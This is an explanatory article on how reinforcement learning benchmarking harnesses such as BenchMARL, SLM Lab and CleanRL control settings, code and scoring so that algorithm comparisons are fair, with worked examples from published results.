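# Benchmarking suites for reinforcement learning and the fair comparison of algorithms

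## Reinforcement learning and the step from a higher score to a better algorithm

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, from numerical rewards. Researchers have used it to play video games and Go, control simulated robots and train language models. The field has many competing algorithms. There are few theoretical guarantees for algorithms that rely on large neural networks, so researchers mostly compare algorithms experimentally, by training each one on the same tasks and seeing which scores higher. Benchmarking suites supply the tasks and the software that runs them.

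### Agents, returns and runs

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by interacting with an environment, which is usually another program, such as a game emulator or a physics simulator. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained agents on seven Atari video games, where the observation is the picture on the screen and the reward is the change in the game score. The problem is hard in large part because the reward for a good move may come thousands of steps later.

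An agent's policy is its rule for acting: how likely it is to take each action in a given situation. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onward, and it normally counts later rewards for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a maze that gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.99, an agent that walks to the goal in 15 to 17 steps earns a return of about 0.85, and one that takes 200 steps to get there earns about 0.13.

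A learning curve plots return against the amount of experience. The curve for one maze agent starts a little under 0.2 because the agent happened to reach the goal early, then stays near zero while the agent is lost, and ends close to the best possible return. Researchers can summarize such a curve by its final height or by its average over all of training, and the choice matters more than one might expect.

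Here, an algorithm is a rule, as described in a paper, for improving an agent's behaviour from experience. Most algorithms leave some values open, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network's weights. Someone has to choose these values, called hyperparameters, before training starts. Patterson and colleagues call an algorithm "fully specified" when every hyperparameter has a value. They compare an algorithm with open hyperparameters to a species of rat, a fully specified algorithm to a subspecies, and a single agent to a single rat.

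Agents trained with the same algorithm on the same task can differ, as rats of one subspecies do. Each training of an algorithm on a task is called a run, and the random seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, including the network's starting weights and the agent's exploratory moves. Changing only the seed gives a different agent, sometimes a very different one. The same paper reports results for 1,000 agents trained with DQN, an algorithm described below, on Mountain Car, a small task in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill. Most agents finished with a return near −450 and a minority near −250, so the average of about −425 describes neither group.

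### Fresh experience and stored experience

Algorithms differ in which experience they can learn from. An on-policy method learns only from experience that its current policy produced, so it discards that experience once the policy changes. An off-policy method can learn from actions that another policy chose, including its own earlier versions, so it keeps a large store of past experience, called the replay buffer, and reuses it many times.

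Four algorithms come up constantly in benchmarks:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) is on-policy. It collects a batch of experience, makes several passes over it, and limits how much it can gain by moving the policy far from the one that collected the batch, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) set out in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*.
- DQN (deep Q-network) is off-policy. A neural network estimates the return that each available action will bring, and trains on random samples from the replay buffer.
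- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is off-policy and handles continuous actions such as the torque on a joint. One network proposes an action and a second estimates its value.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) is off-policy and in its original form also handles continuous actions. It adds a bonus for acting as randomly as the task allows, which encourages exploration.

Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) developed DDPG because DQN has to find the best action in a list. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, they point out that a robot arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions. Finer control makes the list far longer. The choice of tasks can therefore determine which algorithms are included in a comparison.

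The division also affects how much data a method needs. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, attribute much of the field's heavy data use to on-policy learning, since PPO and its relatives need new samples for each round of updates. An off-policy method therefore has an advantage when experience is scarce, as on a real robot, but the advantage may matter little with a fast simulator. The two kinds of method also have different hyperparameters. PPO, for example, has no replay buffer size to tune.

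### Task suites and harnesses

A task is one environment with its reward, and a task suite is a fixed collection of tasks. The best-known suite is the set of Atari 2600 games in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). A benchmarking harness is software that trains several algorithms on several tasks from shared configuration files and records the results.

People confuse environment libraries with training libraries, partly because they are built to fit together. *CleanQRL* (2025), which presents a small library of quantum reinforcement learning algorithms, separates the two and notes that both follow the same conventions, so any algorithm can run on any environment. Liu and David (2026), in *A Reference Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks*, analyzed 18 open-source systems and found much the same split in the code. The systems called "environments" contained 55 of 56 possible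 simulation components, and those called "frameworks" covered 75 of 90 components for learning and for controlling the training loop.

Software that can train algorithms may still lack the tools to compare them. Liu and David define a "Benchmark Manager" as a component that launches runs with a common base configuration and varies the algorithm. They found it as a separate component in only one system, BenchMARL. Some newer packages combine algorithms with the tools to compare them. *RobustRLlib* (2026) covers 17 algorithms designed to withstand changed conditions, and supplies both those conditions and a shared testing protocol.

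Researchers built harnesses because papers used different code, tasks and settings, so scores could not safely be compared across papers. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) complained in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that even a baseline with the same name could have widely different published results. The obvious remedy was to run every algorithm in one place, from one set of files.

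### Putting tasks on one scale

A harness with 26 games produces 26 kinds of score. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, list the usual human reference scores: 30.5 points in Breakout and 69,571.3 in Private Eye. An average of raw scores would mostly be a report on Private Eye. Researchers therefore rescale each task before they combine them:

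normalised score = (score − random) / (reference − random)

"Random" is the score of an agent that acts at random, and "reference" is the score of a human or another strong player. In Pong, random play averages −20.7 and the human reference is 14.6. When Lu and colleagues retrained DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of the game and practises inside it, it averaged −5.5. Its normalised score is (−5.5 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) = 15.2 / 35.3, or about 0.43, which means it covered about 43% of the distance from random play to the human reference.

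*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard reading of a normalised score, in which 1 is human level, a value near 0 is no better than random, and a negative value is worse than random. That reading holds only where the reference is a human, and papers use different references, so the same score in two papers may mean different things. *ANO* (2026), a paper on a new policy-optimisation method, uses human scores for Atari, but for robot-control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator it uses an agent trained with TD3, an improved version of DDPG. Lillicrap and colleagues gave the value 1 to the score of a planning program with full access to the simulator. Schulman and colleagues, when they compared versions of PPO, gave the value 1 to the best result on each task, so adding a stronger entrant would have lowered the others' scores.

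The denominator can also distort normalized scores. *The Arcade Learning Environment* describes an early alternative that divides by the random agent's score alone. The random agent scores almost nothing in Freeway, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 became normalized scores in the thousands. Using two reference points avoids this problem, but a small gap between them still magnifies small differences. In Double Dunk, random play scores −18.6 and the human −15.5, a gap of 3.1 points. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reports −18.1 for the original DQN and −15.6 for a faster implementation of it. That 2.5-point difference raises the normalized score from 16.1% to 96.8% of human performance. The standard deviations across evaluation episodes were 2.6 and 3.6 points, so the difference is about the size of the ordinary variation between episodes.

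### The inference and its five premises

Suppose two algorithms have been through all this and one comes out ahead. The natural conclusion runs: "A scored higher than B in the same harness, so A is the better algorithm." The first half is a record of some runs. The second half is about a rule in a paper, and it extends to settings and tasks that nobody tried. To go back to the rats, the experimenter raced some animals from two subspecies and drew a conclusion about two species. Getting from one to the other takes five premises:

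1. The code carries out the algorithm whose name it bears.
2. The shared settings favour neither algorithm.
3. The training budgets are comparable, and they are the budgets that matter.
4. The difference does not come from chance or from the way researchers summarised the scores.
5. The tasks and the tuning represent the wider claim.

All five are plausible in a careful study. None of them is automatic, and any one can fail while the other four hold.

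A shared harness can still implement an algorithm incorrectly. If its version of PPO has a bug, everyone who uses the harness gets the same bug and attributes its effects to PPO. The two DQN scores in Double Dunk came from different programs with the same listed hyperparameters. The gap between them may well be noise, but a reader who sees only the label "DQN" cannot tell.

Shared settings can favour one algorithm over another. Patterson and colleagues ran a freely available DQN on Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a small spacecraft, with default hyperparameters that suited some other task. It looked much worse than a simple rival, but its performance improved greatly after they retuned it for Lunar Lander. When the settings favour the losing algorithm, the win is more convincing because the settings can't easily explain it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*,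 van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) tested Double DQN, a variant that corrects DQN's overestimation of returns, with the hyperparameters that DQN's developers had used. Double DQN still scored much higher than DQN on several games.

The result of a comparison can depend on which resource the budget limits. Patterson and colleagues imagine one agent that spends 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode and another that finds the goal in 100. The explorer may seem to learn much faster when learning is measured in episodes, since it already plays well by its second, but this advantage may vanish when learning is measured in steps. Computing time can differ even when the number of steps is the same. Lu and colleagues trained DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, two agents that learn a model of the game, under a limit of 100,000 steps per game. DIAMOND scored 19.7 at Pong and DreamerV3 scored −5.5, but DIAMOND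 needed 145 to 150 hours per game on one graphics card, compared with 4 to 4.5 for DreamerV3. Whether that comparison was fair depends on whether the user is limited by steps or by computing time.

The Mountain Car agents show why results from a handful of seeds may mislead through chance. The choice of summary statistic deserves as much suspicion. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with ACER, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, and with a weaker third method, running each three times on 49 Atari games. PPO won 30 games and ACER 18 when the runs were scored by average reward over the whole of training. When the same runs were scored by average reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28 and PPO 19. PPO tended to learn faster and ACER tended to finish with a higher score, so either could be called better, depending on the measure.

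According to Patterson and colleagues, a ranking implies that the winner is the algorithm to use on similar tasks, but the winner can depend on which tasks the suite includes. In runs by Lu and colleagues, DreamerV3 lost to STORM, a third model-learning agent, at Pong by −5.5 to 18.7, yet beat it at Battle Zone by 15,000 to 3,250. Each agent had a single training seed per game, so neither result is firm, but a suite with only one of the two games would have shown a clear winner and missed the opposite result. Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, respond to this sensitivity by generating control tasks whose best policy is known in advance. They can then measure how far each algorithm falls short of the optimum, though only on tasks of that kind.

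Tuning limits the claim in a similar way. If researchers tune hyperparameters on the same tasks they report, the scores measure how well the algorithm performs after that tuning. Someone who wants to use it to run a data centre's cooling system may not realistically be able to try even a handful of configurations, so they need to know how well it performs without tuning.

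## How a benchmarking harness changes the algorithm and keeps the rest fixed

A controlled experiment on a reinforcement learning benchmark changes the algorithm and keeps the task, neural network, amount of training and scoring method fixed. A researcher could do this by editing one program by hand and rerunning it, but with nine algorithms and three tasks the edits become hard to track. A harness tracks them, but it can hold something fixed only if its developers made it a separate setting, and harnesses differ a good deal in what they separate.

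BenchMARL was the only system in Liu and David's survey with a separate component for launching comparisons. It covers multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents, such as a team of robots, learn at once in the same environment. Bettini, Prorok and Moens (2023), in *BenchMARL*, describe a field full of incompatible tools, where each new library focused on certain algorithms or environments and often rebuilt standard parts from scratch. They took their basic parts from an existing library, TorchRL, and added the code for comparisons.

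### Separate files for separate choices

A run in BenchMARL needs an algorithm, a task, a model, a random seed and general training settings. The "model" is the design of the neural network, such as the number and size of its layers. BenchMARL calls a single run an "experiment" and the general training settings the "experiment configuration", which serves as the base configuration for every run.

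The experiment, algorithm, task and model each have their own file in YAML, a plain-text format that lists names and values. None of these values is set in the code, so a reader can look up the discount factor, for example, in a text file.

When BenchMARL loads a file, it puts the values into a Python dataclass, which defines each expected setting and its type. According to BenchMARL's *Configuring* page, the loader accepts all the expected parameters and no others, so a researcher who misspells a setting's name gets an error immediately. In a less strict system, the run might continue with the default value while the researcher believed they had changed it. BenchMARL also waits until a run starts to build the networks and environments, so it can prepare many configurations with little computation and reject faulty ones early.

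The check doesn't test whether a value is sensible. The same page gives a learning rate of 0.03 as its example of a changed setting. The loader will accept this rate because it is a valid number, whether or not the algorithm can learn with it.

BenchMARL users can override a value for one launch without editing any file. For example, adding `experiment.lr=0.03` to the command replaces the learning rate from the file and leaves the other values as they were. Users can override algorithm, model and task settings in the same way, but BenchMARL's developers advise against changing task settings when benchmarking. Adding `task.n_agents=4` changes the number of agents, which creates a different task under the same name. The software will still run the altered task. Each BenchMARL release has its own default configuration, so the version number is enough to identify the settings as long as nobody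 overrode them.

### Twelve runs from one command

An example on BenchMARL's *Running* page compares three algorithms on two tasks, using two random seeds. The user starts the run script with a single command that includes the lists `algorithm=mappo,qmix,masac`, `task=vmas/balance,vmas/sampling` and `seed=0,1`.

MAPPO and MASAC are multi-agent versions of PPO and SAC. QMIX is a Q-learning method like DQN, so it estimates the value of each available action. It then combines the agents' separate estimates into one for the team. Balance and Sampling are tasks in VMAS, a simulator for groups of robots.

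BenchMARL runs every combination of the listed items:

3 algorithms × 2 tasks × 2 seeds = 12 runs

The same comparison can also run from a short script. BenchMARL's source code handles the runs in a few lines, using three nested loops that go through every seed for each task and every task for each algorithm. In this comparison, the seventh run is QMIX on Sampling with seed 0. The code fills in the current algorithm, task and seed for each run, and passes the same experiment configuration and network designs every time.

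The number of runs grows quickly because it is the product of the lengths of the lists. A third seed would add six runs to this example, and a fourth algorithm would add four. The first published BenchMARL results covered 9 algorithms, 3 tasks and 3 seeds, or 81 runs. The harness can run them one after another, in parallel, or as separate jobs on a computing cluster.

Each run repeats the same cycle. The agents collect experience, the harness stores it in a buffer, the algorithm updates the networks using samples from the buffer, and the harness periodically tests the agents in a separate environment. For on-policy algorithms, the buffer holds only the latest batch.

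BenchMARL can write the results to a file in a common format. The file arranges scores by environment, task, algorithm, seed and training step, and lists the return from every test episode at each step. Anyone with the file can later calculate a different summary without training anything again. PPO beat ACER on one summary of the Atari runs and lost on another, and a reader with only the published averages could not have tried a third. Mava, a multi-agent library built on different underlying software, uses the same format, so one analysis program can read results from both.

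### What the runs share

BenchMARL's experiment configuration has 48 settings. Some concern practical matters such as where to save files, and 13 apply only to on-policy or only to off-policy algorithms. Most of the other settings that affect learning have the same value for every algorithm.

| How the setting works | Examples |
|---|---|
| One value for all algorithms | Discount factor, learning rate, gradient clipping (a cap on the size of updates), limit on total experience, how often to test the agents and for how many episodes |
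| One value for on-policy algorithms and another for off-policy | Experience collected per cycle, number of environments running at once, batch size, number of update steps or passes per cycle |
| Off-policy algorithms only | Size of the replay memory, amount of random experience before learning starts, whether to replay some experiences more often than others |

BenchMARL has separate settings for on-policy and off-policy algorithms because a single "batch size" would refer to a piece of the latest batch for PPO but a sample from the replay buffer for SAC. Each algorithm has a label, on-policy or off-policy, that determines which settings it uses.

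Bettini and colleagues write that a benchmark shares hyperparameters across its runs "where possible", while BenchMARL's *Components* page has the stronger wording that a benchmark "shares the same experiment configuration" across all of them. Both are accurate, because every run receives the same file but on-policy and off-policy algorithms use different lines of it. MAPPO and MASAC may therefore train with different batch sizes even though they share a configuration. A comparison between two off-policy algorithms, such as MASAC and QMIX, keeps more hyperparameters fixed than one between MASAC and MAPPO.

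Some settings exist for only one algorithm. For instance, the number of value networks MASAC keeps is set in MASAC's own file. A shared value may also have no effect on some of the algorithms that receive it. The experiment configuration has settings for how quickly the "target network" changes. Many off-policy methods use this delayed copy of the value network for stability, but PPO doesn't have one, so those settings do nothing for MAPPO.

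The learning rate is a more important case. BenchMARL sets it in the experiment configuration, which all algorithms in a benchmark share, so they all use the same rate. Someone who wants different rates for MAPPO and QMIX has to run two benchmarks and combine the results. A single rate is therefore easier to use, though it may not be fair to both algorithms.

Where the developers put a setting can affect what counts as an algorithm. Bettini and colleagues mention HetGPPO, which other work presented as a separate algorithm. In BenchMARL, a user gets HetGPPO by taking IPPO, a version of PPO in which each agent learns independently, turning off weight sharing between agents, and choosing a graph neural network as the model. Weight sharing for policies is an experiment setting and the network is a model setting, so a benchmark that holds both fixed can't compare HetGPPO with ordinary IPPO.

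### When the task changes with the algorithm

BenchMARL can also change the task without the user asking. Some algorithms need continuous actions and others need discrete ones, and VMAS offers both versions of its tasks. Bettini and colleagues call the matching of algorithms to tasks "best-effort", meaning that the harness picks compatible versions where it can. Users can set a preference for continuous actions in the experiment configuration.

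QMIX accepts only discrete actions, while MAPPO and MASAC accept either kind. If the preference for continuous actions is on, the four QMIX runs in the twelve-run example use the discrete versions of Balance and Sampling, and the other eight runs use the continuous versions. The results file still lists all twelve under the same two task names and has no heading for the type of action.

This affected the first published results. Bettini and colleagues trained all nine of BenchMARL's algorithms on Balance, Sampling and a third VMAS task, Navigation. Three were Q-learning methods (QMIX, VDN and IQL) and six were actor-critic methods, which train one network to act and a second, the critic, to judge how well the first is doing. The Q-learning methods scored lower overall, but this does not by itself show that Q-learning is worse at controlling teams of robots.

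Bettini and colleagues say that the Q-learning scores might be lower because of the discrete versions of the tasks, which could hold back an agent in a naturally continuous control problem, so they don't conclude that the algorithm is weaker. A robot with a short list of possible pushes can't make fine adjustments, however well it has learned. Because every Q-learning run used discrete actions, the 81 runs don't show how much of the difference came from the algorithm.

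No single version of the tasks could have solved this, because MADDPG and IDDPG, the multi-agent relatives of DDPG, accept only continuous actions. The other four actor-critic methods accept both discrete and continuous actions, so a researcher could also train them on the discrete tasks, which would take 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 runs. If their scores fell to the level of QMIX, the discrete actions would probably be the cause. If their scores stayed well above QMIX's, the evidence against Q-learning would be much stronger.

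The harness controls another comparison in the same results much better. MAPPO, MASAC and MADDPG had the best overall scores, and each has a close relative (IPPO, ISAC and IDDPG, respectively) that differs mainly in its critic. The critic receives information from the whole team in the three top-scoring algorithms, but only local information in their relatives. Bettini and colleagues attribute the better scores to the team-wide information. Both members of a pair accept the same kinds of action and use the same set of on-policy or off-policy settings, so neither of those can explain the gap. With three seeds per combination, the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

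The experiment settings for these runs came from a folder of values tuned for VMAS. BenchMARL's *Public benchmarks* page lists VMAS as the only environment with such values and marks the collection as a work in progress. For other environments, such as the combat tasks of SMACv2, users either rely on the general defaults or tune the settings themselves.

### Inheriting from a base file

BenchMARL mostly keeps its settings in separate groups. The learning rate is an experiment setting, and nothing in the algorithm's file overrides it. Another common design has one base file and a smaller file for each algorithm that lists only the settings that differ. The algorithm inherits all other values from the base file.

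OpenCDA-MARL, a package for training simulated self-driving cars at a road intersection, combines a file of shared settings with a file for the algorithm. In the example in its *API Overview*, the program first loads a base file whose settings include the simulator, a limit of 2,400 steps and a limit of 500 episodes. It then merges in a file for TD3, the improved version of DDPG. Values in the TD3 file override those in the base file. The TD3 file sets no limits on steps or episodes, so the base limits still apply, but it adds a learning rate of 0.0001 for the network that chooses actions and 0.001 for the critic. OpenCDA-MARL therefore treats the learning rate as part of the algorithm, whereas BenchMARL includes it in the shared settings.

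When each algorithm's configuration file inherits from a base file, common settings can be changed in one place, but neither file alone describes the run. If someone raises the episode limit in the base file to 1,000, every algorithm that inherits the limit will train for longer, but an algorithm whose own file sets 500 will not. The comparison is no longer equal, even though neither algorithm's file has changed. Only the merged configuration shows all the settings a run used.

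Algorithms built on a shared base can still differ in much more than their learning rules. According to OpenCDA-MARL's *MARL Training Infrastructure* page, TD3 uses a network with a memory component that summarizes the surrounding vehicles, followed by layers of up to 1,024 units, while DQN uses layers of 64 and 32 units. TD3 can choose any speed from 0 to 65 km/h, while DQN picks from a list of speeds. TD3 also starts with 1,000 steps in which a ready-made driving agent controls the car. If TD3 scored higher than DQN, the learning rule would be only one of several possible reasons. BenchMARL would at least have given both algorithms the same network design.

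OpenCDA-MARL also has a benchmark manager, but it compares three kinds of driver ("behavior", "vanilla" and "rule_based"), none of which is among the package's five learning algorithms. It still shows how overrides work. The *Benchmark Comparison API* page describes three traffic levels: "safe" with 200 vehicles per hour, "balanced" with 400 and "aggressive" with 600. For each level, the manager copies the base file, changes the relevant values in the copy and starts the simulation with it. The results include which copy the run used.

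The overrides in the copies change the drivers' settings as well as the traffic. Between the safe and aggressive levels, the safety threshold of one driver falls from 4 seconds to 2, and the cautious speed of the rule-based driver falls from 25 to 15. If collisions go up at the aggressive level, the cause may be heavier traffic or a less careful driver. These settings are reasonable for a demonstration of aggressive traffic, but someone who wants to know how a given driver copes with more cars would have to remove the overrides that change the driver.

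The page's sample results are easy to compare wrongly. They list, close together and in the same format, a collision rate of 5.6% for the behavior driver at the safe level and 13.6% for the vanilla driver at the balanced level. These rates were measured with different drivers, traffic and safety settings.

### Sharing code as well as settings

Identical settings don't help much if the programs differ in other ways. Two people who write DQN and PPO separately will make many small decisions differently, and some of these will affect the scores. To limit these differences, *SLM Lab* (2019) presents a harness in which the algorithms share as much code as possible.

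SLM Lab builds each algorithm from three kinds of part. One handles the learning rule and the interaction with the environment, one contains the neural network, and one stores experience. When one algorithm extends another, its code inherits from the other's code. PPO is closely related to a simpler actor-critic method, so SLM Lab's version of PPO inherits that method's code and replaces only five functions, which take up about 140 lines. The paper draws the strong conclusion that any difference in performance between the two must come from those lines.

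This is convincing as an argument about code, and it greatly narrows the search for an explanation. But the conclusion holds only if the two algorithms also use the same settings, and in SLM Lab's more recent Atari runs they did not. The *SLM-Lab Benchmarks* page lists a learning rate of 0.0007 for A2C, an actor-critic method, and 0.00025 for PPO. They also used different optimizers, the procedures that turn errors into changes in the network's weights. A gap between their scores could come from the 140 lines, the learning rate, the optimizer or some mixture. Shared code also has its own risk, since a mistake in the experience store for off-policy methods would harm DQN and SAC but not PPO.

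A practical limit can have the same one-sided effect. In the 2019 benchmark, which covered 77 environments, SLM Lab gave DQN a replay memory of 200,000 steps, where the original work had used a million. The paper gives this and a smaller network layer as likely reasons why its DQN results sometimes fell short of the published ones. SAC's memory was also 200,000 steps instead of a million, because of limited computing power, and SAC typically scored below its published results. PPO has no replay memory, so the limit didn't affect it. SAC still beat PPO on most of the continuous control tasks, which looks like a stronger result given SAC's smaller memory. With a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, for example, SAC scored 2,915 and PPO 1,843.

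SLM Lab handled discrete actions in the opposite way from BenchMARL. SAC in its original form needs continuous actions, but Atari games have discrete ones. BenchMARL would use another version of the task, whereas SLM Lab's developers kept the task and wrote a discrete version of SAC. This version did well on some tasks, scoring 276 on Lunar Lander against 214 for PPO, but on Breakout it scored 3.51, where random play scored 1.26 and PPO 443. Adapting the algorithm keeps the task the same for every algorithm, but it leaves unclear whether the low Breakout score reflects a weakness of SAC or of this particular adaptation.

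SLM Lab organizes its runs in three levels. A session is one run with one seed. A trial is a group of sessions that differ only in their seeds. An experiment is a group of trials with different hyperparameters, such as several learning rates. This arrangement makes it easy to ask how much the results vary with the seed and how much with the settings. (An "experiment" in BenchMARL is therefore a "session" in SLM Lab, which is worth remembering when reading about both.)

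All the settings for an algorithm, its task and its training go in one "spec" file, together with a code that identifies the exact version of the program. To repeat a run, a user retrieves that version and runs the file. One file is simpler to archive than BenchMARL's four files or a chain of files that inherit settings from each other. But each algorithm has its own complete file, and nothing in this design ensures that the task and training settings match between them.

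SLM Lab handles this with a table of standard settings and an instruction to check each file against it. The current version, on SLM Lab's *Running Benchmarks* page, gives these values:

| Type of task | Environments at once | Frames of experience | Frames between log entries | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control | 4 | 200,000–300,000 | 500 | 4 |
| Box2D (simple 2D physics) | 8 | 300,000 | 1,000 | 4 |
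| MuJoCo (simulated robots) | 16 | 1–10 million | 10,000 | 4 |
| Atari | 16 | 10 million | 10,000 | 4 |

According to the page, inconsistent settings make results impossible to compare. But the table doesn't list the learning rate, the discount factor or the network, so "consistent" means much less here than in BenchMARL. On the simulated robots, SLM Lab uses several sets of hyperparameters for PPO: a general configuration with a discount factor of 0.99, another with 0.997 for two tasks, and individual ones for tasks such as Hopper and Ant. For Atari, it recommends trying three variants of PPO per game and keeping the best.

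People also have to do the checking. According to the older page, contributors should compare the file with the standard settings before a run and check the downloaded copy again afterwards. BenchMARL passes one configuration object to every run, so there's no second copy that could differ. SLM Lab's approach lets each algorithm have settings that suit it, but it requires some trust in whoever did the audit.

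Even a strict audit can't fill in missing runs. In the Atari results from January and February 2026, SLM Lab left out a DQN variant because the variant processed about 230 frames per second, compared with about 1,500 for the on-policy methods. The results table compares only A2C and PPO. A later list of tested algorithms includes SAC on 48 Atari games, but the earlier table has no results for off-policy methods.

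Comparisons across releases also need care, because two scores with the same algorithm, game and harness in their labels may come from different experiments. The current version of the Atari environments repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking its new one 25% of the time, and SLM Lab's documentation tells users to expect scores 10–40% lower than in an older version. PPO's score at Pong fell from 20.58 in the 2019 paper to 15.01 in the 2026 runs with the default variant, while its score at Qbert rose from 13,460 to 15,094. Other parts of the software also changed in those years, so these numbers can't isolate the effect of the repeated actions.

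### One script for each algorithm

CleanRL takes almost the opposite approach to shared code. It puts an algorithm in a single file, so a reader can follow PPO from beginning to end without looking up inherited code. A separate launcher runs the file many times.

The launcher needs a list of environments, a number of seeds and a command. The example in CleanRL's *Benchmark Utility* runs the PPO script on CartPole, Acrobot and Mountain Car. With three seeds, this gives nine runs. The launcher creates nine copies of the command, each with a different combination of environment and seed. On a computing cluster, it can number the jobs from 0 to 8 and divide each job number by three. The whole part of the result determines the environment, and the remainder determines the seed. Job 7 gives 2 with a remainder of 1, which selects the third environment and the second seed.

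CleanRL's launcher doesn't take a list of algorithms, so to compare PPO with DQN, a user runs it once with each script and combines the results. The nine PPO runs differ only in environment and seed, but CleanRL leaves it to the user to keep other settings the same between the PPO and DQN runs. The two scripts might use different learning rates, image processing or rules for recording scores, and the launcher does not check for such differences. The user has to read both files to find them. Those two files contain everything the user needs to compare, which isn't true of a harness with several layers of inheritance.

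By default, the launcher also tags each run with the version of the code. CleanRL's developers recommend this for comparing the same algorithm before and after a change to its script. A researcher who changes ten lines of the PPO script can run each version with one command and, because the whole algorithm is in that one file, can see exactly what differs between them.

The number of simultaneous runs can also affect a comparison of training times, though it shouldn't matter much when comparing scores after a fixed number of steps. The example runs up to five together on one machine and limits each to a single processor thread so that they don't compete. For very fast environments, CleanRL recommends one run at a time to get the highest speed.

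### Keeping a record of finished runs

All of these systems help people launch new runs. Researchers can also reuse old runs, which takes less compute and works even when the original researchers used different software. The record of each run must then be complete enough for someone else to know what they are comparing. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) describes a public archive of nearly 25,000 runs, with a combined training time of 72,000 hours. The runs come from a dozen libraries, including CleanRL, and anyone can contribute to the archive.

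Each entry stores the hyperparameters, the versions of the other software used, and the exact command with its random seed. It also stores the final score and other measurements, including training speed, internal measurements of the algorithm, and memory and processor use. For a CleanRL run, a small program can turn the entry into instructions for repeating the run. These set up a fresh Python installation, install the recorded software versions, download the original script and start it with the original settings. The published example is for a single PPO run on Breakout with seed 3.

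Huang and colleagues also used the archive for a controlled experiment on PPO, which trains a network to estimate future returns by fitting it to target values. Most versions of PPO calculate these targets partly from the rewards the agent received and partly from the network's own estimates of what will follow. A simpler method, Monte Carlo, uses the rewards alone. To find out whether the choice matters, the researchers retrieved PPO runs from the Stable Baselines3 library, along with the code and commands that had produced them. They changed only the target calculation and ran the new version three times in each of 15 environments. The Monte Carlo version did worse on the Atari games and about equally well on the simple physics and robot tasks.

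The researchers had to train only the modified version, because the comparison runs already existed. Since they started from the recorded code, they could be fairly confident that the two groups of runs differed in the way they intended. A researcher who wrote a new PPO implementation from a paper's description and compared it with a curve in that paper would have much less reason for confidence.

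The archive does not try to standardize its contents. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the libraries use different terms and evaluation methods. Some researchers record the return while the agent is still exploring. Others pause training and test the agent with exploration turned off, which often gives a higher score for the same agent. If two libraries differ in this way, their curves will differ even if the agents are equally good. The plotting tool will still draw both curves on the same axes, though a careful user may be able to discover the difference from the stored settings.

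Hardware can also affect results. In one of the archive's case studies, researchers ran two large-scale training programs on different arrangements of computers without changing the hyperparameters. The learning curves from Cleanba stayed much the same, but those from moolib's version of IMPALA, an algorithm that divides the work of collecting experience among many processes, varied noticeably. A configuration file listing every hyperparameter would have been identical for all the moolib runs, which is a good reason to store the details of the machine as well, as Open RL Benchmark does.

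## An algorithm and its implementations

Even with identical settings, a comparison depends on the code implementing the algorithm it is named after. Checking this requires knowing what the algorithm includes, which is unclear even for PPO.

### What belongs to PPO

An implementation is a program that carries out an algorithm. Its programmer has to decide everything that the paper describing the algorithm leaves open, such as how to set the network's starting weights or what to do when an episode runs out of time.

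In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared the PPO paper with the original program in OpenAI's Baselines library. They found nine additions in the code that the paper omits or barely mentions. For example, the code rescales observations and rewards, and sometimes lowers the learning rate as training goes on.

Another addition changes how PPO trains its value network, which estimates future returns. The paper moves each estimate V toward a target by reducing the squared error:

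loss = (V − target)²

The code uses the larger of two errors:

loss = max[(V − target)², (V_clip − target)²]

Here V_clip is the new estimate, held within a distance ε of the old one. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the target is 12 and ε is 0.2. If the new estimate has reached 11, V_clip is 10.2 and the two squared errors are 1 and 3.24. The code uses 3.24, which a small change in V would not affect, so this training example stops moving the estimate toward the target until the next batch of experience. Clipping is meant to keep the estimates from changing too quickly.

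Engstrom and colleagues then measured how much such additions contributed to PPO's success. PPO's predecessor, TRPO (trust region policy optimization), also limits how far each update can move the policy, but needs more computation to do it. The additions don't depend on PPO, so the researchers could remove them from PPO and add them to TRPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each estimate on standard benchmark tasks. The additions affected the score much more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that, in the same work, PPO did equally well without its clipping mechanism, the PPO paper's central idea for limiting policy changes.

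Most of the original PPO program's advantage over TRPO came from implementation details that TRPO could have used too. Someone who only wants a trained robot can use the better program, but someone who wants to build on the better idea needs to know where the advantage came from.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, studied these details on a much larger scale. They put more than 50 choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks. Smaller starting weights in the last layer of the policy network raised performance by 66% on Humanoid, a task with a simulated human body, although researchers rarely report how they set those weights. The addition to the value network made performance worse at every value of ε they tried. For other choices, the best setting depended on the task. Rescaling the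 value network's targets, for example, was crucial on two tasks and clearly harmful on another.

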